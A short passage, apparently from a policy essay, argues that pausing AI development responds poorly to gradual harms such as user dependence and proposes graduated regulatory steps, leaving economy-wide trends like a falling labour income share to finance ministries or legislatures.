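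An incident also helps a company identify what to fix before it resumes. Uber could investigate one crash, but a developer that paused because its users were becoming more dependent on AI might not know what to change or when it could safely restart. A pause is therefore a poor first response to most indicators of gradual harm. If the measured harm crossed a low threshold, the regulator could require the developer to share its data with independent researchers. If the harm kept rising, the regulator could require changes to the product, and restrict its use if those changes failed. No single developer can reverse a trend such as a fall in the share of income that people earn from work, so responsibility for that would have to lie with a finance ministry or legislature that can change taxes and benefits.
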